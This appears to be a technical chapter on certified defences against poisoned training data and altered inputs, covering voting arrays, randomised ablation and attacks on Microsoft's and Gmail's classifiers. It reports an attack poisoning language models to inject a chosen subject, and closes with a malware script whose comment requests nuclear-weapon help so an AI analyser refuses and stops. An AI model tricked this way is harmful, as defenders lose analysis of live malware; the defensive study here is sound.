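Let *c*₁ be the number of votes for the leading label and *c*₂ the number for the runner-up. An altered attribute can at most move one vote from the leader to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. After *r* alterations, the lead is at least *c*₁ − *c*₂ − 2*r*. Every other label starts at least as far behind, so apart from the effect of ties, none can overtake the leader with fewer alterations than the runner-up needs.

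To settle ties, the defender numbers the labels in advance, and the lower number wins. The certificate is

*r* = ⌊(*c*₁ − *c*₂ − *τ*)/2⌋,

where *τ* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose 25 learners vote 16 to 8, with one vote for a third label. Four alterations can bring the two leading labels level at 12 votes each, so the certificate is 4 if the leader wins ties and 3 if it doesn't. The rule makes no difference when the lead is odd.

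An attribute that an attacker alters in every training record and again in the input still counts only once, because all those changes reach the same learner. The guarantee requires training to be deterministic, meaning that the same data always produce the same model. Otherwise, retraining alone could change votes.

The proof also applies after an attack. If a vote has a certificate of 5 and the attacker has altered at most five attributes, the answer is the same as it would have been without the attack. But the certificate does not show that the answer is right, since an array can vote for a wrong answer by a wide margin. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the array classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a given size.

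### Eighteen votes to seven

Suppose 25 learners vote 18 to 7 that a file is malicious. The lead is 11, and half of that, rounded down, is 5.

| Attributes altered | Worst possible vote | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 to 7 | malicious |
| 1 | 17 to 8 | malicious |
| 3 | 15 to 10 | malicious |
| 5 | 13 to 12 | malicious |
| 6 | 12 to 13 | harmless |

Altering six attributes succeeds only if each belongs to a different learner and all six votes change. If all six belong to the same learner, only one vote can change.

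The defender can make the attack harder by using the "uncertain" verdict from the PDF detectors. With a 50% agreement threshold, a file needs 19 of the 25 votes to pass as harmless, so the attacker would have to change 12 votes instead of six. The PDF detectors themselves do not have this guarantee, because their trees share attributes.

Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues (2019), in *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted*, had already proved a similar result for altered inputs, though not for altered training data. They bound the error rate over many inputs. In one test, 25 learners judged whether a character in the Arial font was italic. They were wrong on about 6% of 5,248 test inputs, and would be wrong on at most 10% if an attacker altered five attributes of each.

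Those figures come from a sample of *m* test inputs. By their theorem, the chance that the true error rate under attack exceeds the calculated one by more than *ε* is at most exp(−2*mε*²). With 5,248 inputs, the defender can be 99% confident that the true rate is at most about 12%.

### A second round of voting

When there are more than two labels, votes for the less popular ones don't help protect the leading label. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore also test a run-off, a rule that Rezaei and colleagues developed for another kind of array. The two labels with the most votes advance to a second round, in which each learner votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

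Suppose 25 learners give 11 votes to label A, 8 to B and 6 to C, and A wins ties. In a plain vote, A leads by 3, so the certificate is 1. Suppose also that every learner that voted for C ranks A above B, and every learner that voted for B ranks A above C. A then wins the second round against B by 17 to 8, and five votes would have to change for B to overtake A in that round.

The attacker can do slightly better by keeping A out of the second round, which takes four changes. After three changes, A has 8 votes, and B and C have 17 between them. To eliminate A, B and C would each need at least 9, so they are one vote short. The certificate is therefore 3, compared with 1 for the plain vote.

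The run-off uses the same trained learners. It raised certified accuracy by up to 3.8 percentage points on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and 12.3 points on handwritten digits (MNIST). With only two labels, it is the same as a plain vote.

### Randomised ablation

The main earlier method for certifying predictions on inputs with few altered attributes takes its votes from a single classifier. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) make many copies of an input and hide all but a few randomly chosen attributes in each. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label is the prediction.

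If an input has *n* attributes, each copy keeps *e* of them and the attacker alters *m*, the share of possible copies that contain at least one altered attribute is

1 − C(*n* − *m*, *e*)/C(*n*, *e*),

where C(*n*, *e*) is the number of ways to choose *e* attributes from *n*. With 1,024 pixels, 15 of them kept and ten altered, this is about 14%. The attack cannot affect the other copies, so a label that would win more than about 64% of the votes keeps its majority.

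Testing every possible copy would take too long, so the defender estimates the vote from a random sample of up to 100,000. The certificate therefore holds only with high probability. It also covers only altered inputs, because the classifier trains on all the attributes and any of them could carry poisoned values.

On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified a median of 8 altered pixels, compared with 4 for an earlier method based on random noise. In actual attacks, their classifier withstood a median of 31. The certified number can be far lower than the number of pixels known attacks have to alter, because the guarantee must also cover attacks that nobody has invented.

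### Results on images and tables

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their array with Jia and colleagues' improved version of randomised ablation. Besides the two image collections, they used weather records, where the task is to predict the temperature to within 3°C, and house sales in Ames, Iowa, where the task is to predict the price to within 15%. For temperature and price, the array's answer is the median of the learners' predictions. The median stays below the upper limit as long as most of the predictions do, and it stays above the lower limit under the same condition, so the certificate for two labels applies to each limit.

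The table shows the settings with the highest median certificate. Wrong answers count as having no certificate, so a median of 13 means that at least half of all test inputs are classified correctly and would still be if 13 attributes were altered.

| Data | Attributes | Learners | Accuracy, array | Median certificate, array | Accuracy, ablation | Median certificate, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
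| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 115 | 62.4% | 13 | 64.7% | 10 |
| MNIST | 784 | 60 | 87.2% | 12 | 93.1% | 10 |
| Weather | 128 | 21 | 76.1% | 4 | 75.2% | 1 |
| Ames | 352 | 21 | 65.5% | 3 | 67.2% | 1 |

With fewer learners, the array can match the ablation method's median on CIFAR-10 and reach 75.0% accuracy, about ten points higher than the ablation method. On digits, it is three points more accurate at the same median.

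The comparison on the weather and house data partly reflects the choice of learning algorithm. The array used decision trees, while ablation used linear models because ablation generally doesn't work with trees. When the array also used linear models, its best medians fell to 3 and 2, still higher than ablation's.

The array also certified a CIFAR-10 prediction in 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for ablation, but it was slower to train. On a single desktop computer, training 115 learners took about 17 hours, while training the ablation classifier took less than two.

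The array's certificates also cover the training data. With 180 learners on CIFAR-10, the array classified 41% of test images correctly with a certificate of at least 25 pixels. An attacker could change the same 25 pixels in all 50,000 training images, 1.25 million pixels in total, without changing any of these predictions.

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) notes in its comparison with ablation that a median gives only partial information. With 115 learners, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 50% at 13 altered pixels to 37% at 26 and 8% at 52. A classifier that gives every picture the same label would do better at 52 pixels, with a certified accuracy of 10%, because no alteration can change its answer.

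### More learners, fewer attributes each

With more learners, the array can lose more votes, but each learner has fewer attributes and makes more mistakes. For two labels, if *T* learners vote and a share *q* of them are right, the certificate is about

*T*(*q* − ½).

In the 18-to-7 example, *q* is 72% and the formula gives 5.5, which rounds down to 5. Doubling the learners to 50 would improve the certificate only if more than 61% of them were still right.

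The results for CIFAR-10 with run-off voting show where the gain ends. A single network that sees every pixel is 95.4% accurate.

| Learners | Pixels per learner | Accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 205 | 91.8% | 2 |
| 25 | 41 | 78.6% | 8 |
| 55 | 19 | 70.3% | 11 |
| 115 | 9 | 62.4% | 13 |
| 200 | 5 | 56.4% | 9 |
| 250 | 4 | 53.5% | 5 |

The array of 115 learners has the largest certificate, but it is 33 percentage points less accurate than the single network on unattacked images. Suppose an attacker who can alter 13 pixels always fools the single network. The array is right on at least half the attacked images, so it is sure to be more accurate overall only if more than about 40% of all images are attacked. With five learners and an attacker who can alter only two pixels, the threshold is about 7%. The array with the largest certificate is therefore rarely the best choice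 unless attacks are very common.

How the defender divides the attributes also matters. Hammoudeh and Lowd got their best results on images by assigning pixels to the learners in turn. With 25 learners, each learner then gets one pixel from every run of 25 neighbouring pixels, much as the 2019 proposal takes one attribute from each correlated group. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 points over a random division. Giving each learner a separate block of the picture was much worse than a random division, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information and many blocks miss the centre. For the weather data, assigning attributes in turn had no consistent advantage.

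The sets of attributes can overlap, but then one altered attribute can change several votes. Overlapping sets did slightly better than a random division, but usually worse than dealing out the pixels in order. If each learner uses *k* of *n* attributes and the sets don't overlap, an attacker can reach half of the learners by altering about 0.5*n*/*k* attributes. Mesterharm and colleagues proved that even the best possible overlap raises this only to about 0.69*n*/*k*. To withstand twice as many alterations, the defender still has to give each learner about half as many attributes.

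### What counts as one alteration

The certificate covers a number of altered attributes, but a single change an attacker makes in the world can alter many. Adding a paragraph to an email changes its length, several word counts and perhaps the proportion of links. If each change can affect at most *m* learners, a certificate of *r* guarantees the answer against only ⌊*r*/*m*⌋ changes. In the vote of 18 to 7, the guarantee covers two changes if each affects two learners, and none if each affects six.

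Hammoudeh and Lowd have in mind systems such as a sensor network, where each attribute comes from a different sensor and an attacker who controls one sensor can falsify its readings in every record. They do not deal with a source that supplies several attributes. On the weather and house data, they divide the attributes at random, so the attributes from such a source would usually go to several learners.

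A defender could instead give all the attributes from one source to the same learner, so that the certificate would be measured in corrupted sources. But this would limit the number of learners to the number of sources, and the learners would differ more in quality. It also conflicts with the advice to spread correlated attributes across learners. For example, spreading an image's pixels gives each learner a view of the whole picture, but a sticker that covers 24 neighbouring pixels in a row can then corrupt the inputs of 24 learners.

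With 180 learners on CIFAR-10, feature partition aggregation classified 41.6% of pictures correctly and guaranteed that altering any 24 pixels, in any arrangement, would not change those predictions. BagCert, a defence designed for stickers, certified between 43% and 60% of pictures, depending on the sticker's shape, but its guarantee weakens or disappears if there are several stickers.

Preprocessing can also break the guarantee. If the defender discards every training record that contains an implausible value, an attacker who controls one attribute could choose which records all the learners train on. Combining attributes from different learners' sets into new ones causes the same problem. To keep the certificate valid, the defender must clean and transform each learner's data separately.

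### Altered labels and small changes

In the basic method, every learner trains on all the labels, so one false label could in principle change every vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd assume that the labels are correct, but an appendix gives two ways to drop this assumption. The first divides both the training records and the attributes among the learners. The second lets each learner see its attributes in every record but only its own share of the labels, and trains it with a method that can also use unlabelled data. In either case, the prediction holds as long as the total number of altered attributes and labels does not exceed *r*.

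They prove this but do not test it, and the loss of information could be severe. With 115 learners on CIFAR-10, each would have nine pixels per picture and labels for about 435 pictures.

The proof also needs each record's assignment to stay the same when its attributes or label change, but the appendix does not state this condition. The appendix's assignment rule can depend on both. If it does, changing a label could move the record to another learner and affect two votes, and changing one attribute throughout the data could reshuffle records across the whole array. Assigning records by a fixed serial number would avoid this.

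The certificate does not cover small changes to all the attributes. An attacker who makes every pixel slightly brighter alters 1,024 attributes, which is more than any certificate covers. Hammoudeh and Lowd leave guarantees for other kinds of change to future work. Mesterharm and colleagues suggest building the array from learners that already tolerate small changes, so that it could withstand a few large alterations and many small ones at the same time.

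### Splitting the records instead

*Deep Partition Aggregation*, by the same researchers as randomised ablation, inspired feature partition aggregation. It divides the training records among the learners, and each learner uses all the attributes. A fixed rule assigns each record to a learner based on the record's contents, so adding or deleting a record changes at most one vote. The certificate is expressed as a number of records added or deleted.

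| Manipulation | Attributes split | Records split |
|---|---|---|
| A few attributes of the input | covered | not covered |
| A few attributes in every training record | covered | not covered |
| A few training labels | not covered | covered |
| A few records added or deleted | not covered | covered |
| Small changes to every attribute of the input | not covered | not covered |

Splitting the records therefore protects against the omission attack, as long as the attacker deletes only a few records. It does not protect against evasion, because all the learners see the altered input.

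It also offers no guarantee against the spammer who adds a few thousand falsely labelled messages. A certificate cannot exceed half the number of learners, so the defender would need many thousands of learners. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, certificates for split records typically cover less than 1% of the training data.

### Assigning records by risk

The usual rules spread false records roughly evenly across the learners. In *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025) tried grouping suspicious records so that they would spoil as few learners as possible. Three indicators mark a record as risky: its distance from the boundary between the classes, the labels of similar records, and its distance from the centre of each class. One version sends the records marked by the most indicators to a single learner and spreads the rest evenly.

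The test used a collection of emails in which an attacker had relabelled some of the spam as legitimate. Between 2% and 11% of the training records had false labels. On average, a single model caught 80.4% of the spam. A defender who knew which records were false would have caught 84.5% by sending them all to one learner, or 87.4% by deleting them.

Without that knowledge, sending the riskiest records to one learner caught 2.0 percentage points more spam than the single model, compared with 1.4 points for the standard rule. The gain rose to 4.7 points when at least 6% of the records were false. Below 6%, the risk-based arrays were slightly worse on average than a single model.

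The details of the rule matter a great deal. When a single warning sent a record to the one learner, the array caught 47 percentage points less spam than the single model. Bena and colleagues also set the indicators' thresholds separately for each of the two attacks they tested, which a real defender could do only by anticipating the attack. On a second data set, about musk molecules, even a defender who knew which records were false did worse with an array than with one model. That data set was small, and the false labels were concentrated among similar molecules, so moving those records left the other learners with little information about such molecules.

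These results have no certificate because the indicators compare each record with the others, so altering one record can change how the rest are assigned. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) states that a certificate requires each item's assignment to be independent of the value of any other item that an attacker could alter. The paper extends record splitting to networks of linked items by putting each link or label in exactly one learner's share.

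### Newer certificates

The ordinary certificate assumes that a single false label is enough to change a learner's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many false labels each learner can withstand. If every learner in the vote of 18 to 7 needed three false labels to change its vote, the attacker would need 18 false labels to change the result, and the certificate would rise from 5 to 17.

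This changes the trade-off between the number of learners and how much data each one gets. In the paper's experiments, arrays with a few robust learners had stronger guarantees than arrays with very many learners. The exact calculation works only for sufficiently wide neural networks.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies record splitting to language models, with 20 models that vote on each piece of the text they produce. In its tests, an attacker altered 10% of the training examples to inject a chosen subject into a model's answers. At the lower of two randomness settings, the attack succeeded 24.3% of the time against a single model and 1.6% against the array when the subject was Starbucks, and 35.7% and 1.5% when it was Donald Trump. The vote stopped most of the attacks even though that much altered data would normally reach all 20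 models, which is far more than any certificate for the array could cover.

A certificate can also help find the altered attributes. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) uses votes over random subsets of an input's attributes, as randomised ablation does, and ranks the attributes by their influence on the result. It can guarantee, with 99% confidence in its main tests, that a certain share of the words an attacker altered will be among those it reports as important. The guaranteed share falls as the attacker alters more words and rises as the method reports more words.

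Other researchers certify a single network without a vote. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (2025) checks whether changing a few pixels could alter a network's answer. It is faster than an earlier verifier on most images, but its tests allow only three to five altered pixels, and some checks run out of time. The network keeps all its attributes, so it avoids the loss of accuracy that comes from dividing them across an array, but the result covers only altered inputs.

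## Microsoft's malware classifiers: fake telemetry in the training data

Nearly all tests of these arrays have used attacks designed by researchers, but Microsoft has faced real attackers, who sent false data to the systems that train its malware classifiers. Parikh, Treit and Stewart (2018) described the episode in *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, presented at the Black Hat security conference on 9 August. All three worked on Windows Defender, the antivirus software that comes with Windows.

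Windows Defender's classifiers learn partly from telemetry, the reports that customers' computers send to Microsoft about the files they encounter. Attackers sent fake telemetry to make the classifiers treat certain malware as harmless. Parikh and colleagues describe "suspected tampering activity", so Microsoft partly inferred the attackers' purpose.

### False reports about a digital certificate

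According to the slides by Parikh, Stewart and Treit, the attackers wanted to quickly build a good reputation for a digital certificate. Software publishers sign files with these certificates so that computers can check who published them. They are unrelated to the certificates that prove a prediction cannot change. If thousands of computers report harmless files signed with the same certificate, a classifier may treat the next file signed with it as harmless too. The attackers could then use the certificate to sign malware.

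The false traffic targeted Windows 8. Microsoft first noticed it because a high percentage of traffic had no classification. This warning resembles MD3's count of uncertain inputs more than a comparison between learners. The investigation also found low-volume attacks and attacks that used unsigned files.

The attackers had guessed the main attributes the models used, which the slides list as time, traffic and digital certificate. Microsoft's team added complementary models that used additional attributes. These filtered fake traffic out of the telemetry, and the old and new models together removed it from the training data. Parikh and colleagues do not explain whether disagreement between the models revealed the fake traffic.

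### What Microsoft published

Black Hat's outline of the talk dates the attacks to early 2017. A chart in the slides shows the share of traffic classified on Windows 7, 8 and 10 from 15 February to 14 March. Its axis includes 29 February, which did not exist in 2017, and its two-day steps fit the 2016 calendar. Either the axis is wrong or the chart shows data from 2016.

A second chart compares the share of traffic classified with and without the complementary models from 7 February to 3 May 2017. It has no printed values, but its scale runs from 60% to 100%, so the two shares can differ by at most 40 percentage points. The chart measures only how much traffic was classified, not how accurately, so it would count the attackers' files as classified even if the system wrongly trusted their certificate.

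The slides do not state how much of the telemetry was false, how many computers sent it or what the additional attributes were. They also do not report whether the false telemetry let any malware through, or whether the existing classifiers had become less accurate before the filtering began.

This account comes from Microsoft itself and includes no control group. Microsoft could have measured the harm by training a second copy of its classifiers on the unfiltered data and testing both copies on files with known labels. Without that comparison, the slides show that Microsoft removed traffic it believed to be false, but not how much damage this prevented.

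### Thirty classifiers and a second layer

By February 2018, about 30 models were running in parallel in Windows Defender's cloud service, according to Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018). Microsoft updated most of them daily. Simpler models on customers' computers handled files first and sent a description of suspicious ones to the cloud.

Parikh and colleagues recommend that the models differ in their attributes, algorithms, training data and settings. They list nine examples:

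| Attributes | Algorithm | Number of attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the program file | Tree ensemble | over 10,000 |
| Indicators chosen by researchers | Boosted trees | over 190,000 |
| Behaviour | Boosted trees | over 6 million |
| Fuzzy hashes, first set | Random forest | over 512 |
| Fuzzy hashes, second set | Linear model | over 10 million |
| File contents, behaviour and context | Averaged perceptron | over 16 million |
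| Researchers' indicators and fuzzy hashes | Averaged perceptron | over 12 million |
| Simulated run of the file | Neural network | over 150,000 |
| Real run on an isolated machine | Neural network | over 10 million |

A fuzzy hash is a short code that comes out similar for similar files. An averaged perceptron is a simple linear classifier.

Some of these attribute sets overlap, so the guarantee of feature partition aggregation does not apply.

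A second layer of learners combines the first layer's verdicts or probabilities, a method called stacking. It takes these outputs as attributes and learns from labelled files how much weight to give each classifier. Many classifiers handle only certain kinds of file, so Microsoft adds attributes that record which outputs are missing.

Stacking can reach a different result from a majority vote. In one of the talk's case studies, three classifiers gave a file a 6%, 7% and 8% probability of being malicious, and a fourth gave it 99%. A majority vote would have let the file through. Three stacked models rated it at 27%, 84% and 91%, and the 91% score was high enough for a malware verdict. The drawback is that an attacker might have needed to fool only the fourth classifier.

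Stacked models accounted for 12% of the malware blocks made in the cloud. The other 88% came from the rest of the cloud service.

Running the models in the cloud also makes them harder to study. An attacker can repeatedly test malware against the models on a customer's computer without Microsoft noticing, but testing it against the cloud models requires querying a service that Microsoft can monitor. Unlike the hidden learner in Predict-Detect, however, the cloud models affect the answer the attacker receives.

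### Tests with corrupted classifiers

Parikh and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker compromises one of the classifiers beneath the stacked model. They corrupted an increasing share of the inputs and concluded that the stacked model was robust at a false alarm rate of 1%. The slides show the result only as a chart and do not identify the compromised classifier. If the stacked model gave that classifier little weight, the test was easy to pass.

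They also added classifiers that gave random answers. With ten of these, the stacked model caught 95.85% of malware, down from 96.18%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0.87% to 0.91%. It therefore missed about 9% more malware, which is a small increase given how much noise was added.

Random answers are much easier to deal with than an attacker's. They are unrelated to the correct labels, so the second layer can learn to ignore them. A skilled attacker would leave a classifier accurate on everything except a few chosen files, and the second layer would learn to rely on that classifier.

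False labels can also affect the second layer, since it too learns from labelled files. If the same false reports enter both layers, the second may learn to rely more on the classifiers that the attacker has misled. Microsoft keeps a fixed proportion of each label in its training data and checks incoming telemetry for anomalies before training. Fixed proportions prevent a flood of "harmless" reports from changing the balance of labels, but the false reports can still displace genuine ones.

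Another of Microsoft's checks showed that such tests can easily overstate a stacked model's performance. The model detected 92.2% of malware in an hour of live data, but some of its attributes correlated directly with the training labels and so revealed part of the answer. After Microsoft filtered out the known leaks, the model detected 82.0%. It is unclear from the slides whether the tests with corrupted classifiers used the filtered attributes.

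As further evidence, the talk cites *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models* by Stokes, Wang and colleagues (2017). They assumed an attacker who knew every network fully and changed a file's attributes one at a time for 20 steps. A majority vote among three or five networks resisted this attack better than the two other defences in the study. But the networks apparently all used the same 50,000 attributes, and the attacker did not touch the training data, so the experiment provides little evidence about Microsoft's response in 2017.

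### Different attributes or more information

Microsoft added new models and new attributes at the same time, so the incident cannot show which helped. If the attackers had perfectly copied normal values for time, traffic and certificate, no number of learners using only those attributes could have distinguished their reports from genuine ones. A single learner might have detected the reports by using one attribute that the attackers had not copied.

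A fair test would compare three systems on the same traffic:

- several models that use only the old attributes
- one model that uses the old and new attributes together
- separate models for the old and new attributes.

If the single model did as well as the separate ones, the extra information would explain the improvement. If the separate models did better, dividing the attributes would explain some of it.

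Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes a later case in which an array of learners caught new ransomware because one of them had extra information about it. On 24 October 2017, a neural network gave the ransomware an 81.6% probability of being malware. The service required 90% to block a file, so the ransomware ran on the first victim's computer, and eight more people fell victim. Meanwhile, Microsoft ran the file on an isolated machine and recorded what it did. A network that used these observations as well as the file's other attributes gave it 90.7%, and the service blocked it for the tenth customer, 14 minutes after the first.

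Another reason to split attributes among learners is that poisoned data makes the attackers' certificate look like a reliable sign of a harmless file. A learner with every attribute may rely on the certificate and give the new attributes little weight, but a learner without the certificate has to use other attributes.

Microsoft's later "monotonic" models are a more direct test of this idea because they use less information. Their scores depend only on attributes that point towards malware, so adding harmless-looking attributes to a file cannot lower its score. They do not use digital certificates, and a reputation built on fake traffic would not directly lower a file's score.

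Microsoft introduced the first of these models in late 2018 and used stacking to combine them with the ordinary ones. They catch less malware overall, but one of them blocks malware that no other model catches on an average of 200,000 devices a month. This is better evidence for attribute diversity than the 2017 incident, since the models succeed by leaving attributes out. However, the count is Microsoft's own and has no matching figure for false alarms. The evidence also concerns altered files rather than altered training data.

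### Shared data at antivirus companies

Manipulated data had already caused false alarms in Microsoft's malware detection in 2013. On 6 March, attackers fed its automated systems hundreds of harmless files containing fragments of the patterns that antivirus products use to recognise malware. The next day, the systems issued three incorrect detections, which affected hundreds of thousands of customers, according to Jia and Batchelder (2013). Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. These systems generated detection patterns automatically, so the attack was similar to poisoning a learner, but not the same.

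*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) reports that the attackers submitted about 300 of the files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products and shares them with the companies that make those products. Many companies passed the files on and created detections for them. One of Microsoft's partners raised a false alarm because of a copied pattern.

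Anyone who counted the companies' verdicts as independent votes would have been misled. Microsoft stopped giving credit for detections by other companies and began monitoring its telemetry for anomalies. That August, two of the attackers' files still turned up in the collection an independent laboratory used to test antivirus products.

AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records a later case that also involved VirusTotal. Someone used a code-rewriting tool to produce many variants of one ransomware file. Some variants would not run, but they still received the original family's label. Those labels would be in the training data of every learner that uses the shared collection.

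### False votes on email

Mail providers face false votes like those in the spam example. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider. Its method found 1.1 million accounts that attackers might have taken over to vote "not spam", with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

Google gives a more recent account of the same problem. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. The attackers reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Gmail combines a reputation system, a linear classifier, a neural network and other methods, but Bursztein presents this combination as a defence against altered messages. For poisoned training data he recommends other measures:

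- Limit how much of the training data can come from a small group of users or internet addresses.
- Run the new classifier alongside the previous one and compare their answers on the same traffic.
- Require the new classifier to pass a fixed test on selected attacks and ordinary messages.

Per-user limits are less effective against someone who controls a million accounts. Comparing the old and new classifiers can expose false labels, because the old classifier was not trained on the latest labels, but it can miss slow poisoning. If each daily update changes 0.1% of the answers, every comparison looks normal, but the total change could reach 6% after 60 days. A defender could also compare against a much older version, although ordinary drift would also increase disagreement with that version. Bursztein does not report how much any of these measures reduced the harm.

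### A script aimed at AI analysis

Antivirus companies continue to recommend several kinds of detection. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026) describes a malicious script that the security company ESET found in an attack on Ukraine. In a comment added to the script, the attackers asked for help making a nuclear weapon. ESET believes they wanted an AI system to react to the request and stop analysing the script.

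ESET's Juraj Janosik recommends supplementing AI analysis with other methods, including reputation systems and running files on isolated machines. The comment would not change what the script does when it runs. The attack targets the analysis of a single file, not the training data. ESET gives no figures for how often it works.
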